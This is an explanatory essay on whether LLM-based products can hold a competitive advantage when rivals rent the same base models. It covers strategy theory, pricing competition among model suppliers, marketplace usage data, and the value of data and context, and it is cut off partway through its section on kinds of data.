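# Where the competitive advantage of LLM-based products lies when many firms can rent the same models

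## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text so that it can answer questions, draft documents and carry out tasks described in ordinary words. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies attempt it; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most companies that sell AI software rent a trained model from one of these suppliers or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy and run. They then build software around it for lawyers, doctors, programmers or customer-service departments. The base model is the trained model on its own, and an LLM-based product is the software that uses it.

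If rivals can rent the same base model on the same terms, it is not obvious what could make one product better than another or keep it profitable once others have seen how it works. Many investors and software companies say the difference comes from what surrounds the model: the data a product can access, how it selects the relevant parts, and the instructions it sends with them.

### What happens to a lawyer's question

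Legal software is a good example because several competing products work in much the same way. *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape* (Mandal and Sinha, 2026) describes two of them, Harvey and Legora. Suppose a lawyer using such a product is advising on the sale of a client's business and asks which of the client's supply contracts the other party can cancel if the business changes hands. The base model has no access to those contracts, so on its own it could explain what a change-of-control clause is but not identify which contracts contain one.

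The question goes first to the harness, the software that runs the exchange (many technical papers call it the scaffold). The harness identifies the client and piece of work the question concerns, and checks what this lawyer may see. Law firms keep internal barriers, called ethical walls, between teams whose clients have opposing interests. Harvey's link to iManage, a document store that law firms use, preserves these barriers. Someone had to negotiate and build that link before the lawyer asked the question. Context gathering means obtaining the right to data and a working connection to it.

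The client may have four hundred supply contracts. The harness searches them for passages about ownership, assignment and termination, and keeps perhaps thirty. This selection is called retrieval, and one reason for it is cost. Suppliers charge by the token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word, and a base model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send everything the model needs each time. The investment firm Activant Capital, in *The Last AI Switching Cost?* (2026), compares the model to a lawyer who rereads the whole file before each phone call and charges for the reading. In an academic test of long conversations that the firm cites, sending the full history takes about 26,000 tokens per question. At $3 per million tokens, that is roughly 8 cents per question, or $78,000 a month for a product that answers a million questions a month.

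In the next step, called prompt construction, the harness combines standing instructions (to cite the clause behind every statement and to say so when a contract doesn't address the question), the thirty passages, the lawyer's question as written, and perhaps an example of a good answer. The base model, which has done nothing until now, reads this prompt and either writes an answer or outputs a request for more information, such as whether a court decision about these clauses is still good law. The harness sends that request to a research service, adds the result to the earlier material, and calls the model again. Harvey, for example, uses LexisNexis, a legal publisher whose citation service validates cases and statutes. A hard question may take many such rounds. The context is everything the model receives on a given call, from the instructions to the latest search result.

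Before returning the answer, the harness can check that the cited clauses exist and that the quotations match. In Harvey's case, it can also file a draft under the right client with a record of versions. Mandal and Sinha add less visible functions, including tracking progress through long tasks and updating the harness's own procedures based on how users respond.

At the other end of the range, a product may be little more than a text box and one fixed instruction, which critics call a wrapper. There is no sharp line between a wrapper and Harvey, since both send text to a model their makers do not own. In either case, an engineer could switch to another supplier's model and keep the rest of the product, though it might then perform better or worse.

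### Creating value and keeping it

In strategy research, competitive advantage means something narrower than being good at one's work. The university textbook chapter *Competitive Advantage* starts from the value a firm creates, which is the most that a customer would pay for the product minus what the product costs to make:

value created = willingness to pay − cost

A firm has an advantage over a rival if it creates more value than the rival. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $100 for one product to review a contract and up to $90 for a competing product to do it. Each review costs either maker $30, including renting the model. The first maker creates $70 of value and the second $60, so the first has a $10 advantage.

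How much of the $70 the first maker keeps depends on the competition. The rival can cut its price to as low as $30, which would leave the law firm $60 better off. To win the sale, the first maker has to leave the law firm at least $60 better off too, so it can charge no more than $40. It therefore keeps at most $10 of the $70, which is the size of its advantage over the rival. Amason and Ward draw the same distinction in their account of strategic management: a firm creates value for its customers and captures some of it as profit. The share a product's maker keeps is its value capture.

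The first maker can lose that $10 in two ways. If the rival copies whatever made the first product better, both products create $70 of value, competition pushes both prices towards $30, and the customer keeps all of that value. If the better review instead depends on a database that a publisher licenses only to the first maker, the publisher can raise its fee by up to $10 and take the whole profit, even though the product is as good as before and no rival has copied anything.

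A moat is a lasting obstacle to copying or, more broadly, to rivals competing away a firm's advantage. Fortune (2023) credits the investor Warren Buffett with the theory behind the term. Switching costs are a common kind of moat. A customer who would have to retrain staff and move years of records will accept a somewhat worse or more expensive product. This kind of moat protects a firm from rivals but does little against a supplier with strong bargaining power, as the publisher's fee shows.

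### Barney's four tests

The standard way to judge whether an advantage will last comes from Jay Barney, a professor of strategic management. In *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage*, Barney (1991) assumed that firms hold different resources and that these differences persist. A resource can be anything a firm controls, from a patent to a reputation. Barney proposed four tests of whether a resource can support a lasting advantage.

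The resource must be valuable, meaning that it helps the firm serve customers better or more cheaply. A courier company's depot beside a motorway junction is valuable because it takes an hour off every route. The resource must also be rare. A card reader is valuable to a café, but every other café has one, so it wins no customers from them. Third, the resource must be hard to imitate. The first café in town to offer a loyalty card has something rare only until its rivals introduce their own, whereas a café with a long lease on the only kiosk inside the railway station has something they cannot reproduce. Finally, rivals must not be able to get the same result with a different resource. A taxi driver who spent years memorising a city's streets had knowledge that was valuable, rare and very slow to copy, but satellite navigation let other drivers find their way without it.

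Barney later added the condition that the firm be organised well enough to use its resources. *The RBV*, a review of objections to this framework (the resource-based view), recommends moving it into a "genuinely dynamic framework". This is a serious point for LLM-based products because the theory assumes that differences between firms last, and a new base model can make a difficult task easy within months.

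### From "no moat" to "context is the moat"

The word "moat" became common in the debate about language models through the leak of an internal Google document. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer there, wrote it in early April 2023. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI would win the race in AI, because open-source developers were overtaking both. The parameters of LLaMA, a model from Meta, had leaked the month before, and students and hobbyists were adapting it for a few hundred dollars. One such model, Koala, cost $100 to train, and in more than half of comparisons people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce", and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

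Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note that they did not agree with it. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023), a software developer's post from the same day, called it the most interesting writing on the subject in some time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said he thought the memo was real but its conclusions were wrong.

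The facts that worried Sernau about companies that train models looked like good news for companies that rent them. In *The New Moats* (2017, revised 2023), Chen, an investor at Greylock, argued from the history of software that when a free alternative appears in one layer of technology, some of the value there moves to the layers next to it. Linux and Android, for example, made application makers less dependent on Windows and iOS. Free models should therefore help whoever builds on models. Rickard made a more practical case in a short note, *Foundational Models Are Commodities*. Developers could choose among more than 24 public models from eight providers and swap one for another by changing a single line of code. The difficult engineering was in coordinating models with databases and other software, and in filtering material down to what a model could take in. Rickard's note contains the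 main parts of the later argument, but it doesn't claim that this engineering would stay difficult.

Cheap models help every product maker alike, however, so sceptics argued that anybody could copy a product built on GPT. Chen conceded that most start-ups building on models lacked a sufficient moat and also risked competition from their own supplier, as the writing tool Jasper was facing from OpenAI. In *Defensibility & Competition*, Gil responded to the charge that each such company was "a mere wrapper on top of GPT". Nearly all young software companies have the same weakness, Gil replied, because five people can clone a product that another five built in under a year. The companies that last add their defences later, through links with other systems, long contracts, a broad range of features or a data set of their own. Gil, an investor, also thought that people tend to overrate data as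 a defence, except in very large consumer products and a few specialised fields.

Data about how a particular customer's business works nevertheless became the favourite answer. According to Activant Capital, AI companies have mostly pitched this moat to investors since 2023, on the grounds that the model is rented and competitors copy the interface within a quarter. Haber (2025), in *Context is King*, distinguished being different from being hard to displace. Skill with models makes a product impressive, Haber argued, but defensibility comes from owning a whole workflow, becoming the place where a customer keeps its records, and knowing which mistakes are unacceptable in a given trade. Sankar (2026), in *If Intelligence Is Abundant, What Is the Moat?*, defined performance as intelligence times context, with the laboratories supplying intelligence to everyone. By June 2026, Tunguz (2026),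 in *The Golden Age of AI Applications*, placed the moat in the harness. As market evidence, Tunguz cited Salesforce's agreement to pay $3.6 billion for Fin, a customer-service company that had used open-source models.

Nearly all of these people have a financial interest in the answer. Haber works for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and illustrates the argument with companies from its portfolio. Chen's firm had just invested in LlamaIndex, which makes software for connecting company data to models. Sankar runs Atlan, a data-software company. project44, which published *Why context is the only agentic moat*, sells supply-chain software. Microsoft has argued that models will become a commodity, as flat-screen televisions did, and that the value will lie in grounding them in a company's own emails and files. It sells Copilot, which does this. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), whose academic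 paper *The Headless Firm* places differentiation in personalised interfaces and specialist execution, disclose that they founded a company in that business.

A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, points out how well the ecosystem argument of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suits Microsoft, but still judges it probably right. Some large users of AI share the view, including the bank JPMorganChase, which lists *Context-driven architectures will be everything* among its technology trends for 2026. But the number of people repeating the argument is poor evidence for it, because so many of them would gain if others believed it.

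They also disagree, often without remarking on it, about whose context it is. In the version that start-ups pitch, the record builds up inside the product and ties the customer to it. Nadella (2026), in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, gives it to the customer. A firm should be able to replace a general-purpose model and keep the "company veteran" expertise in its own systems, and this expertise becomes the firm's intellectual property. In August 2026 Activant Capital withdrew its earlier support for the start-ups' version on similar grounds. New software can write the accumulated record into a database that the customer already owns, and the lock-in then leaves with the record. (Activant now favours the makers of that software and invites them to get in touch, so the retraction has an interest behind it as well.)

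Barney's own reading is harsher. In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, Wingate, Burns and Barney (2025) accept that models are becoming alike but deny that a clever product built on them stays ahead. They imagine several start-ups selling automated therapy. The one with the best prompt, or the best real transcripts to train on, may stand out at first, but its lead disappears. The lasting advantage goes to a company with something outside the technology, such as relationships that bring it patients. They think even proprietary data gives weak protection, because adapting a model to a new task will take less and less of it. Both camps therefore agree that the base model gives no lasting advantage, but they disagree about whether anything a company feeds to the model can provide one.

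### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument that context is the moat needs four claims.

1. Base models are interchangeable. Any competitor can rent or download one that is about as good, at about the same price, so the model sets no product apart.
2. With the model held equal, context decides quality. Users get noticeably better work from the product that has better data, better retrieval and better prompts.
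3. Rivals cannot easily copy that advantage, or reach the same result by another route.
4. The product's maker keeps the resulting profit, and its suppliers do not.

Premise 1 implies that the base model is, in Barney's terms, valuable but not rare. Premise 2 implies that context is valuable, and premise 3 adds that it is rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. Premise 4 is about how the money is divided, which Barney's four tests don't cover. The strong form of the argument also claims that products can differ only through context. Gil and Chen would both object to that, because their lists of moats include sales contracts, brand and size, which have nothing to do with what a model reads. Economists call such things complementary assets when an invention needs them to make money.

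Any one of the four premises can fail while the other three hold, and that can be enough to harm a company. Suppose a firm translates patents. Over twenty years it has built technical glossaries that nobody could reproduce and that improve the output of any model, and it pays little for the model it rents. Then a supplier gives a competitor exclusive use of a new model that makes half as many errors without a glossary. Premise 1 no longer holds, and the firm loses its customers even though it still has its glossaries.

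A second company corrects business English and owns a private archive of ten million edited letters. Its competitors have equally good models but cannot get the archive, and no supplier has the bargaining power to cut into anyone's profits. But the base model already corrects letters so well that readers cannot tell whether the archive was used. Premise 2 fails here because the archive, though rare and inimitable, has no value for this purpose.

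A hypothetical case illustrates premise 3. Two founders connect a rented model to public planning records and write careful instructions for reading them. Builders find the answers far better than the model's answers alone, and they sign up in large numbers. Six weeks later, four other companies have connected to the same records and written much the same instructions. Prices drop to the cost of running the service, so the builders still get excellent answers and keep the entire benefit.

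Premise 4 fails for a company that answers drug-safety questions for hospitals under an exclusive licence to the one reference work that pharmacists trust. The company could use any leading model. Its answers are clearly better than its rivals' because the licence prevents them from using the reference work. When the licence comes up for renewal, the publisher looks at the company's accounts and sets the new fee just below its annual profit, leaving the company with little of it.

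## Whether base models are interchangeable

People often summarize premise 1 by calling base models a commodity. A commodity is a good, such as diesel, that varies so little between sellers that buyers choose on price. Applied to base models, the word combines three claims: rival models do equally good work, a product maker can switch between them cheaply, and competition keeps the price of using a model close to the cost of running it.

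One of these claims can be true while another is false. Two makes of printer may print equally well, but if each accepts only its own ink, changing printers means throwing away any spare cartridges. Two garages may sell the same diesel, but if the second is forty miles away, the first can charge well above cost. Premise 1 can also hold when the models are not equally good. If one model were far better than the rest and every product maker could rent it on the same terms, renting it would give none of them an advantage over the others.

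### Why identical goods sell at cost

The economic theory behind the word "commodity" is Bertrand competition. Suppose two suppliers sell inference, which means running a trained model to produce an answer, of exactly the same quality. Each spends $2 on computing for every million tokens it serves. Customers together want 1,000 million tokens a day and would pay up to $10 per million.

If both suppliers charge $10 per million tokens, each sells 500 million tokens a day and earns $8 per million, or $4,000 a day. If one lowers its price to $9.90, every customer moves to it, and it earns $7.90 per million on 1,000 million tokens, or $7,900 a day. The other supplier sells nothing, so it drops its price to $9.80. The undercutting continues until both charge $2, which is their cost per million tokens. At that price neither can do better, because a supplier that charges more loses all its customers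 and one that charges less loses money on every sale.

The $2 is the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. It excludes the cost of training the model because each supplier has already spent that money. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to remove all the profit.

A margin returns if one of the assumptions changes. If customers think the first supplier's answers are worth $3 more per million tokens, it can charge just under $5 while its rival charges $2. If each supplier has enough computers for only 600 million tokens a day, one of them can raise its price to $10 and still sell the 400 million tokens that the other cannot serve, earning $3,200 a day instead of nothing. If switching suppliers costs a customer the equivalent of $1 per million tokens, its current supplier can charge it just under $3.

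Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that inference comes unusually close to Bertrand's conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with models that behave much alike, as customers can see from hundreds of public tests. For a growing share of uses, an open-weight model is good enough. The suppliers' costs are similar because new training methods spread quickly between companies. A data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, so location doesn't let a supplier overcharge the way a railway could in a valley where it ran the only line. Suppliers could hardly agree to keep prices high, since the makers of slightly weaker models would undercut them. Routing software, which sends the same request to whichever supplier a developer chooses, removes most of the work of switching suppliers.

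Narayanan and Kapur also looked at six older industries that spent heavily on infrastructure. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies expanded their capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of their revenue as net profit. If AI suppliers kept 5%, they would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year to recover $4–8 trillion of investment over five years. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output. Narayanan and Kapur expect the suppliers to escape such low margins by selling their own applications.

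Narayanan and Kapur's forecast is about a mature market. They accept that expensive training runs still produce better models and that computing capacity may be short today, but they expect both conditions to pass. They acknowledge that the research firm SemiAnalysis disagrees and thinks scarce computing power will keep suppliers' margins high. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar doubts the historical comparison with railways and telephone companies, whose thin profits he blames on regulation.

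In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Evans comes to a similar view of quality by asking how a supplier could get permanently ahead. About half a dozen organisations offer models of nearly equal ability, and they overtake one another every few weeks. Evans knows of no mechanism that would give one of them a lead the others could never match. Windows gave Microsoft such a lead because its users attracted developers, whose programs attracted more users. Models have no equivalent so far. Evans thinks this could change if models learned continuously from use, or if one company had private data on a scale that others could not buy. Rising costs might also leave only a few suppliers, as happened with airliners, though Evans does not predict whether the survivors would earn high or low margins.

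A supplier's lead can be large but temporary. If its model is clearly the best for three months and then falls behind, Evans's account still holds, but products that use other models may perform noticeably worse during those months.

### Prices and performance in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights it planned to publish. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared it with its main rivals on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of tests covering reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge. Kimi K3 came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5, from xAI, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored slightly lower.

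| Model | Input price ($ per million tokens) | Output price ($ per million tokens) | Speed (tokens per second) | Cost of running the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 73.4 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 57.6 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 68.7 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 4.40 | 176.8 | $712 |
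| Grok 4.5 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 52.0 | $640 |

The last column is a better guide to what a buyer pays than the token prices, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens in the tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. Its output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the whole index with it cost only 29% less. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the six models.

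Claude Fable 5 cost nearly nine times as much to run through the index as Grok 4.5, which is hard to reconcile with a commodity market, where sellers charge similar prices. But prices near the top can change. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) puts the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol's output at $20 per million tokens as of 24 September, a third less than in July. If its input price fell in proportion, running the index with it would cost about $2,300, slightly less than with Kimi K3.

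DeepSeek R1, which another Chinese company released in January 2025, had been a much bigger price shock. It roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning, and its output cost $2.19 per million tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

Taboga compared share prices around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3. Between 24 and 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17.0% and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while the Chinese model developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5% both times. Taboga interprets this to mean that R1 led investors to expect less demand for chips, whereas Kimi K3 added another credible supplier at a price already on the market, which hurt companies with a similar model and little else to sell. Alibaba and Tencent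 also develop models but have other large businesses, and their shares fell 0.7% and 1.3%.

Taboga warns that these are raw price changes, not estimates of the releases' effects. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies and reacting to an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Even an estimate that isolated the releases' effects would be only indirect evidence for premise 1, because share prices reflect expected profits, and a supplier's profits can fall for many reasons besides a rival model that does the same work.

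### What buyers choose

Usage records are a more direct test. OpenRouter is a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models through a single interface, so they can switch models by editing one line of code. If buyers treat models as interchangeable anywhere, they should do so there.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that in 2025 closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, processed about 80% of the tokens and took over 95% of the revenue. They cost about six times as much as open models. (The average prices Taboga quotes from this research, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, imply a ratio of about eight, as does the 87% discount in a summary by MIT Sloan.) Closed models scored only about 10% better on the main tests, and open models usually caught up within three to six months.

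Some customers paid for a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and better on the tests. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving those customers to the better model would have saved $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. Their data cannot show why the customers stayed. They may have trusted the supplier more, wanted to avoid the work of switching, or valued qualities that the tests miss.

Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 23% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week beginning 20 July 2026. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80%, because Nagle and Yue averaged over several months and counted closed models from every developer, while Taboga took a single week and counted only those four American companies. Taboga's earlier estimates are a fairer comparison. The four companies had 64% of tokens in January 2025 and 62% in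 January 2026, so nearly all of the fall to 23% happened in six months. Use of their models still grew almost fortyfold over the eighteen months, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, because total use grew more than a hundredfold.

Models on OpenRouter rank differently by spending than by tokens. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), six of the nine most-used models in the week to 22 November were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens between them, against 19 trillion for the three American ones. But in software implementation, the task on which OpenRouter's customers spend most, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026). Customers seem to send large volumes of undemanding work to cheap models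 and pay more where mistakes matter more.

All these figures come from a small and unusual part of the market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) puts OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at about 2%. Its records exclude consumer apps and requests that companies send directly to a supplier or through a cloud provider. Its customers also chose a service designed for switching, so they probably change models more readily than a bank with a negotiated contract. This makes it more striking that in 2025 they were willing to pay about six times as much for closed models.

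Under Bertrand competition, where sellers offer identical products and compete on price, a small price cut wins every customer. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This comparison is crude because better models tend to cost more, which mixes the effects of price and quality. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test by using day-to-day price changes among companies that host the same open-weight model. When a host cut its price by 1%, use of the model on that host rose by slightly more than 1%. Even when the weights are identical, most customers do not quickly switch to the cheapest host, perhaps because hosts differ in speed and reliability.

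The claim that price stays near cost fits open-weight models much better than closed ones. More than twenty companies compete to host some open-weight models, so if one host charges far more than the cost of computing, others can undercut it. The developer of a closed model, however, decides who may sell it. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same test scores, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30% throughout the study period.

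### Where a better model wins customers

If models were equally good for practical purposes, a slightly better one would attract few buyers. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tested this in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, using weekly records of 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. Price cuts played almost no part in this shift, since developers changed the list price of a closed version in less than 5% of months. The price of a given level of ability fell by about 70% a year because new models arrived.

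Claude 3.5 Sonnet is their clearest example. In early 2025 it took more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue without changing its price. Anthropic then released a successor, and within four weeks the older model had lost three-quarters of that share. A commodity seller could not hold four-fifths of a market at a premium price. But a product maker who expected that position to last would have been wrong within months, as Evans's argument implies.

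Demirer and colleagues also found that new Sonnet models drew customers mainly from older Sonnet models, which suggests that some buyers prefer a particular family. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, on average across all frontier versions, only a tenth to a third of the share a model lost went to its developer's own newer models. In both studies, though, buyers moved quickly to models they considered better.

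How much ability matters depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues estimated a number, θ, for how strongly buyers respond to it. If one model scores a standard deviation higher than another (a common statistical unit for the spread of scores) and is otherwise the same, then approximately:

share of the better model = share of the weaker model × e^θ

Across all uses θ is 2.74, so the better model gets about fifteen times the share. The table gives the results for six tasks, with the multiplier calculated from θ.

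| Task | θ | Share multiplied by about | Weeks until a frontier model's share halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.03 | 21 | 9 |
| Finance | 2.20 | 9 | 19 |
| Translation | 1.83 | 6 | no measurable fall |
| Health | 1.59 | 5 | 38 |
| Legal | 1.51 | 4.5 | 22 |
| Trivia | 0.54 | 1.7 | 37 |

The estimates of θ use data from April 2024 to May 2025. When Zhang and colleagues included later, less complete data, every estimate fell, but programming still had the highest and trivia the lowest. The estimate for trivia is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Translation buyers appear to care about ability yet stay with the same model, partly because they adopt new models slowly, so a version is still gaining users for most of its first year. Demirer and colleagues found a similar division between programmers, who use models close to the frontier, and people who translate or play characters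 in interactive fiction, who mostly use much less able ones.

The gaps between models are largest on long pieces of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

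A small difference in reliability can explain a gap of that size. Suppose a project has fifty steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 98.25% of the time will complete about 41% of projects, while one that does so 96.9% of the time will complete about 21%. Someone asking the two models single questions would hardly notice a difference. The close scores on public tests that Narayanan and Kapur rely on can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide for a company whose product carries out whole projects.

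### Who can rent the best model

Product makers can usually rent a leading model at a published price, so their products need not differ much even when the available models do. On several occasions in 2026, however, some product makers could not rent one.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described both events in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A withdrawal harms only the products that depend on the model, so for nineteen days makers who could change models quickly had an advantage. A limited release helps the companies that get access first, because their rivals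 cannot rent the same model.

Suppliers also run out of capacity. Taboga reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it did not have enough computers to meet demand. As in the example of the two suppliers, this capacity limit means that a customer who arrives too late may be unable to buy at the published price.

Customers' own rules narrow the choice further. Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies often need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal responsibility when something goes wrong. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. A product maker can avoid sending data to China by running DeepSeek's open weights on its own computers, but it then has to provide the hardware, monitoring and guarantees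 itself, and some customers may still refuse the product.

### Changing the model inside a finished product

Changing one line of code, as Rickard described, connects a product to a different model but doesn't make the product work well with it. Suppose a model tends to overlook clauses near the end of a long contract, so the makers of a legal product have programmed their harness to send contracts in halves. They then switch to a model that reads whole contracts correctly but sometimes invents clause numbers. Splitting the contracts now adds cost for no benefit, and the harness has no check for invented numbers. The makers have to discover the new model's faults, rewrite the instructions and repeat their tests before a lawyer can rely on the answers.

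*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how companies' experience with a model affects competition between suppliers. As a company runs a product on one family of models, its staff learn where the models fail and how best to instruct and test them. This makes the next model in the same family cheaper to adopt, but only some of the knowledge is useful with a rival's model.

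Suppose that adapting a product to an unfamiliar model costs $100,000. After a year with supplier A, the staff can adapt it to A's next model for $40,000. Half of that $60,000 saving carries over to supplier B, so adopting B's model would cost $70,000. The customer has no reason to switch unless B's offer is worth at least $30,000 more than A's, so A can charge up to $30,000 more than B for an equally good model.

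In Xu and colleagues' theoretical model, a supplier may charge a low fee at first so that the customer builds up more of this experience, then recover the money later. The strategy works less well if the customer can take its experience to another supplier. The paper is about incentives and does not measure real companies' switching costs.

The evidence on whether firms treat models as interchangeable is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the firms that used several sent over 90% of their requests to one of them, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing work between equals. But Borri and colleagues found that the average OpenRouter account used more than five models, and that seven in ten accounts used at least two suppliers. Zhang and colleagues followed individual applications and found that older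 versions lost share within each one, which means the same applications were moving from model to model. Savings can also outweigh the work of switching. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Product makers cannot avoid this work by staying with one supplier. Model developers stop serving a version after a median of about sixteen months, so a product that lasts five years will need several new models. Each replacement is a chance to test a rival's model, and a company that has kept a good set of tests can do so with little extra work.

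### The tasks for which premise 1 holds

Premise 1 holds best for short tasks that many models already do well. Translation, trivia and role-play are examples in the OpenRouter data, and sorting emails and extracting dates from invoices are probably similar. For these tasks, a product maker can choose among several adequate open-weight models, pay little more than the cost of computing, and change supplier without most users noticing. Its choice of model will therefore not set its product apart.

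Buyers in law and health respond less to a model's ability than programmers do, and they switch models more slowly. Premise 1 is a reasonable approximation for answering a question about a document or drafting a standard letter. It is less accurate for long assignments, and even less accurate where a hospital's or law firm's rules exclude some suppliers. The evidence is limited, since legal and health requests each make up less than 1% of the classified traffic on OpenRouter, and the data excludes large organisations with their own contracts.

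For programming and for long, multi-step projects, the choice of model can double the share of work that a product completes successfully. The part of premise 1 that still holds is that competitors can normally rent the same leading model, and that another will overtake it within months. A product maker can therefore fall behind by being slow to adopt new models. If a coding company takes six months to adopt a new frontier model, that model will have lost more than four-fifths of its share by then, at the rate Zhang and colleagues measured for programming.

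## Context gathering: which data sets a product apart

Two legal products built on the same base model can give different answers because only one has access to the client's contracts. Context gathering is the work of getting that access, so it bears on premise 2. Whether it also supports premise 3 depends on how easily a rival can get the same data.

### What no model can work out for itself

Suppose two furniture companies look identical in every public source, but one's landlord can end the lease on 30 days' notice and the other's must give 90. A base model given only the public sources has the same information about both companies, so at best it can estimate which notice period is more common. Better reasoning would not help, because the difference appears only in the leases.

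Besides private records like these, models lack information about recent events and unwritten practices. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so they contain nothing about a judgment that a court published last week. If the event is public, any product can easily fill that gap with a web search. Unwritten practices are harder to capture. A law partner may accept weaker contract terms from long-standing clients than from new ones without ever having recorded the rule, so someone has to ask the partner or infer the rule from years of drafts.

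Sometimes the useful data doesn't exist yet. The start-up x.ai made a software agent that arranged meetings by email. Its founder, quoted in Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?*, said that Google had no relevant data at all, even though it ran email and calendar services. Google's archives contained no negotiations between people and a software agent. To get that data, a company had to let an agent email people and record their replies.

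### Five kinds of data

Public data is open to anyone. Cleaned public data is public data that someone has checked, organised and linked. Licensed data belongs to a publisher or other owner that charges for access. The customer's own data includes its contracts, emails and internal procedures. Records of use build up as people work with a product, and consist of their corrections, their decisions and sometimes the outcomes of those decisions.

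All five can be valuable in Barney's sense, because they can improve an answer. They differ on the other three tests.

| Kind of data | Example in law | Rare among product makers? | Hard to imitate? | Hard to substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Court judgments | No | No | No |
| Cleaned public | Judgments linked to the later ones that overruled them | Somewhat | Yes, if the checking takes years | No, where several firms have done it |
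| Licensed | A publisher's commentary | Only under an exclusive licence | Yes | Depends on rival publishers |
| The customer's own | A client's contracts | No, if the customer admits several makers | No, because rivals can read the originals | Yes |
| Records of use | Lawyers' corrections to drafts | Often | Depends on how many a rival needs | Not if a better model makes them unnecessary |

Tucker (2020) describes earlier work that applied the same four tests to data. Rarity is a particular problem because, as Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) point out, one firm's use of data leaves just as much for everyone else, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. Any number of firms can use the same file, unlike a station kiosk, which only one café can occupy. Data stays rare only if a law, a contract or secrecy restricts access to it.

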